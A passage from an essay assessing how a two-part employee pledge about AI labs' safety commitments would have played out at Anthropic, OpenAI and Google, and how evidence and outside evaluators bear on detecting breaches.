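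Either sentence can take effect without the other. If signatories stopped work only after both a weakening and a dangerous act, a lab could avoid a walk-out by breaking its promise without changing the text. The second sentence is a fixed-text trigger. The first gives signatories a proportionate response when the text changes, and lets them state publicly that they still hold the company to the old clause. If they later walked out, managers would find it harder to claim that nobody had objected at the time.

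If Anthropic employees had signed the pledge with version 2.2 as the fixed text, the first sentence would have led to a statement by late March 2026. The second would probably have taken effect in November, when the company reported in its share filing that it had met its research threshold. Signatories would have had the 259 days between the rewrite and the filing to recruit colleagues and press for reports in the old terms.

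At OpenAI, signatories would have made a statement in spring 2025 but might never have stopped work. The company no longer publishes the with-safeguards score that the old limit depended on. If signatories had repeated the old test themselves, the released version of Astra would probably have scored low because it refuses most requests for help with attacks, so the pledge would have preserved a rule that was easy to satisfy. At Google, even the original statement allowed "additional protocols" instead of a hold, so a breach would have been difficult to show.

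The pairing addresses the complaint about proportion fairly well and makes honest revision much easier. It helps only partly with reinterpretation, because someone still has to decide what the listed clause forbade. It does little about vague promises, which are hard to breach or weaken.

Evidence would remain the main difficulty. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports METR's estimate that AI capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as before, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Someone relying on the lower end of the range could have disagreed, and the old threshold used a different measure.

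Outside evaluators might be able to check whether the company would be in breach of the clauses it has removed. Amodei proposes that labs let independent evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's, and says that Anthropic has begun to do this. Signatories could use their public statement to ask that these evaluators include this check in each report. The company would have to agree to that, but signatories would also learn something from a refusal.
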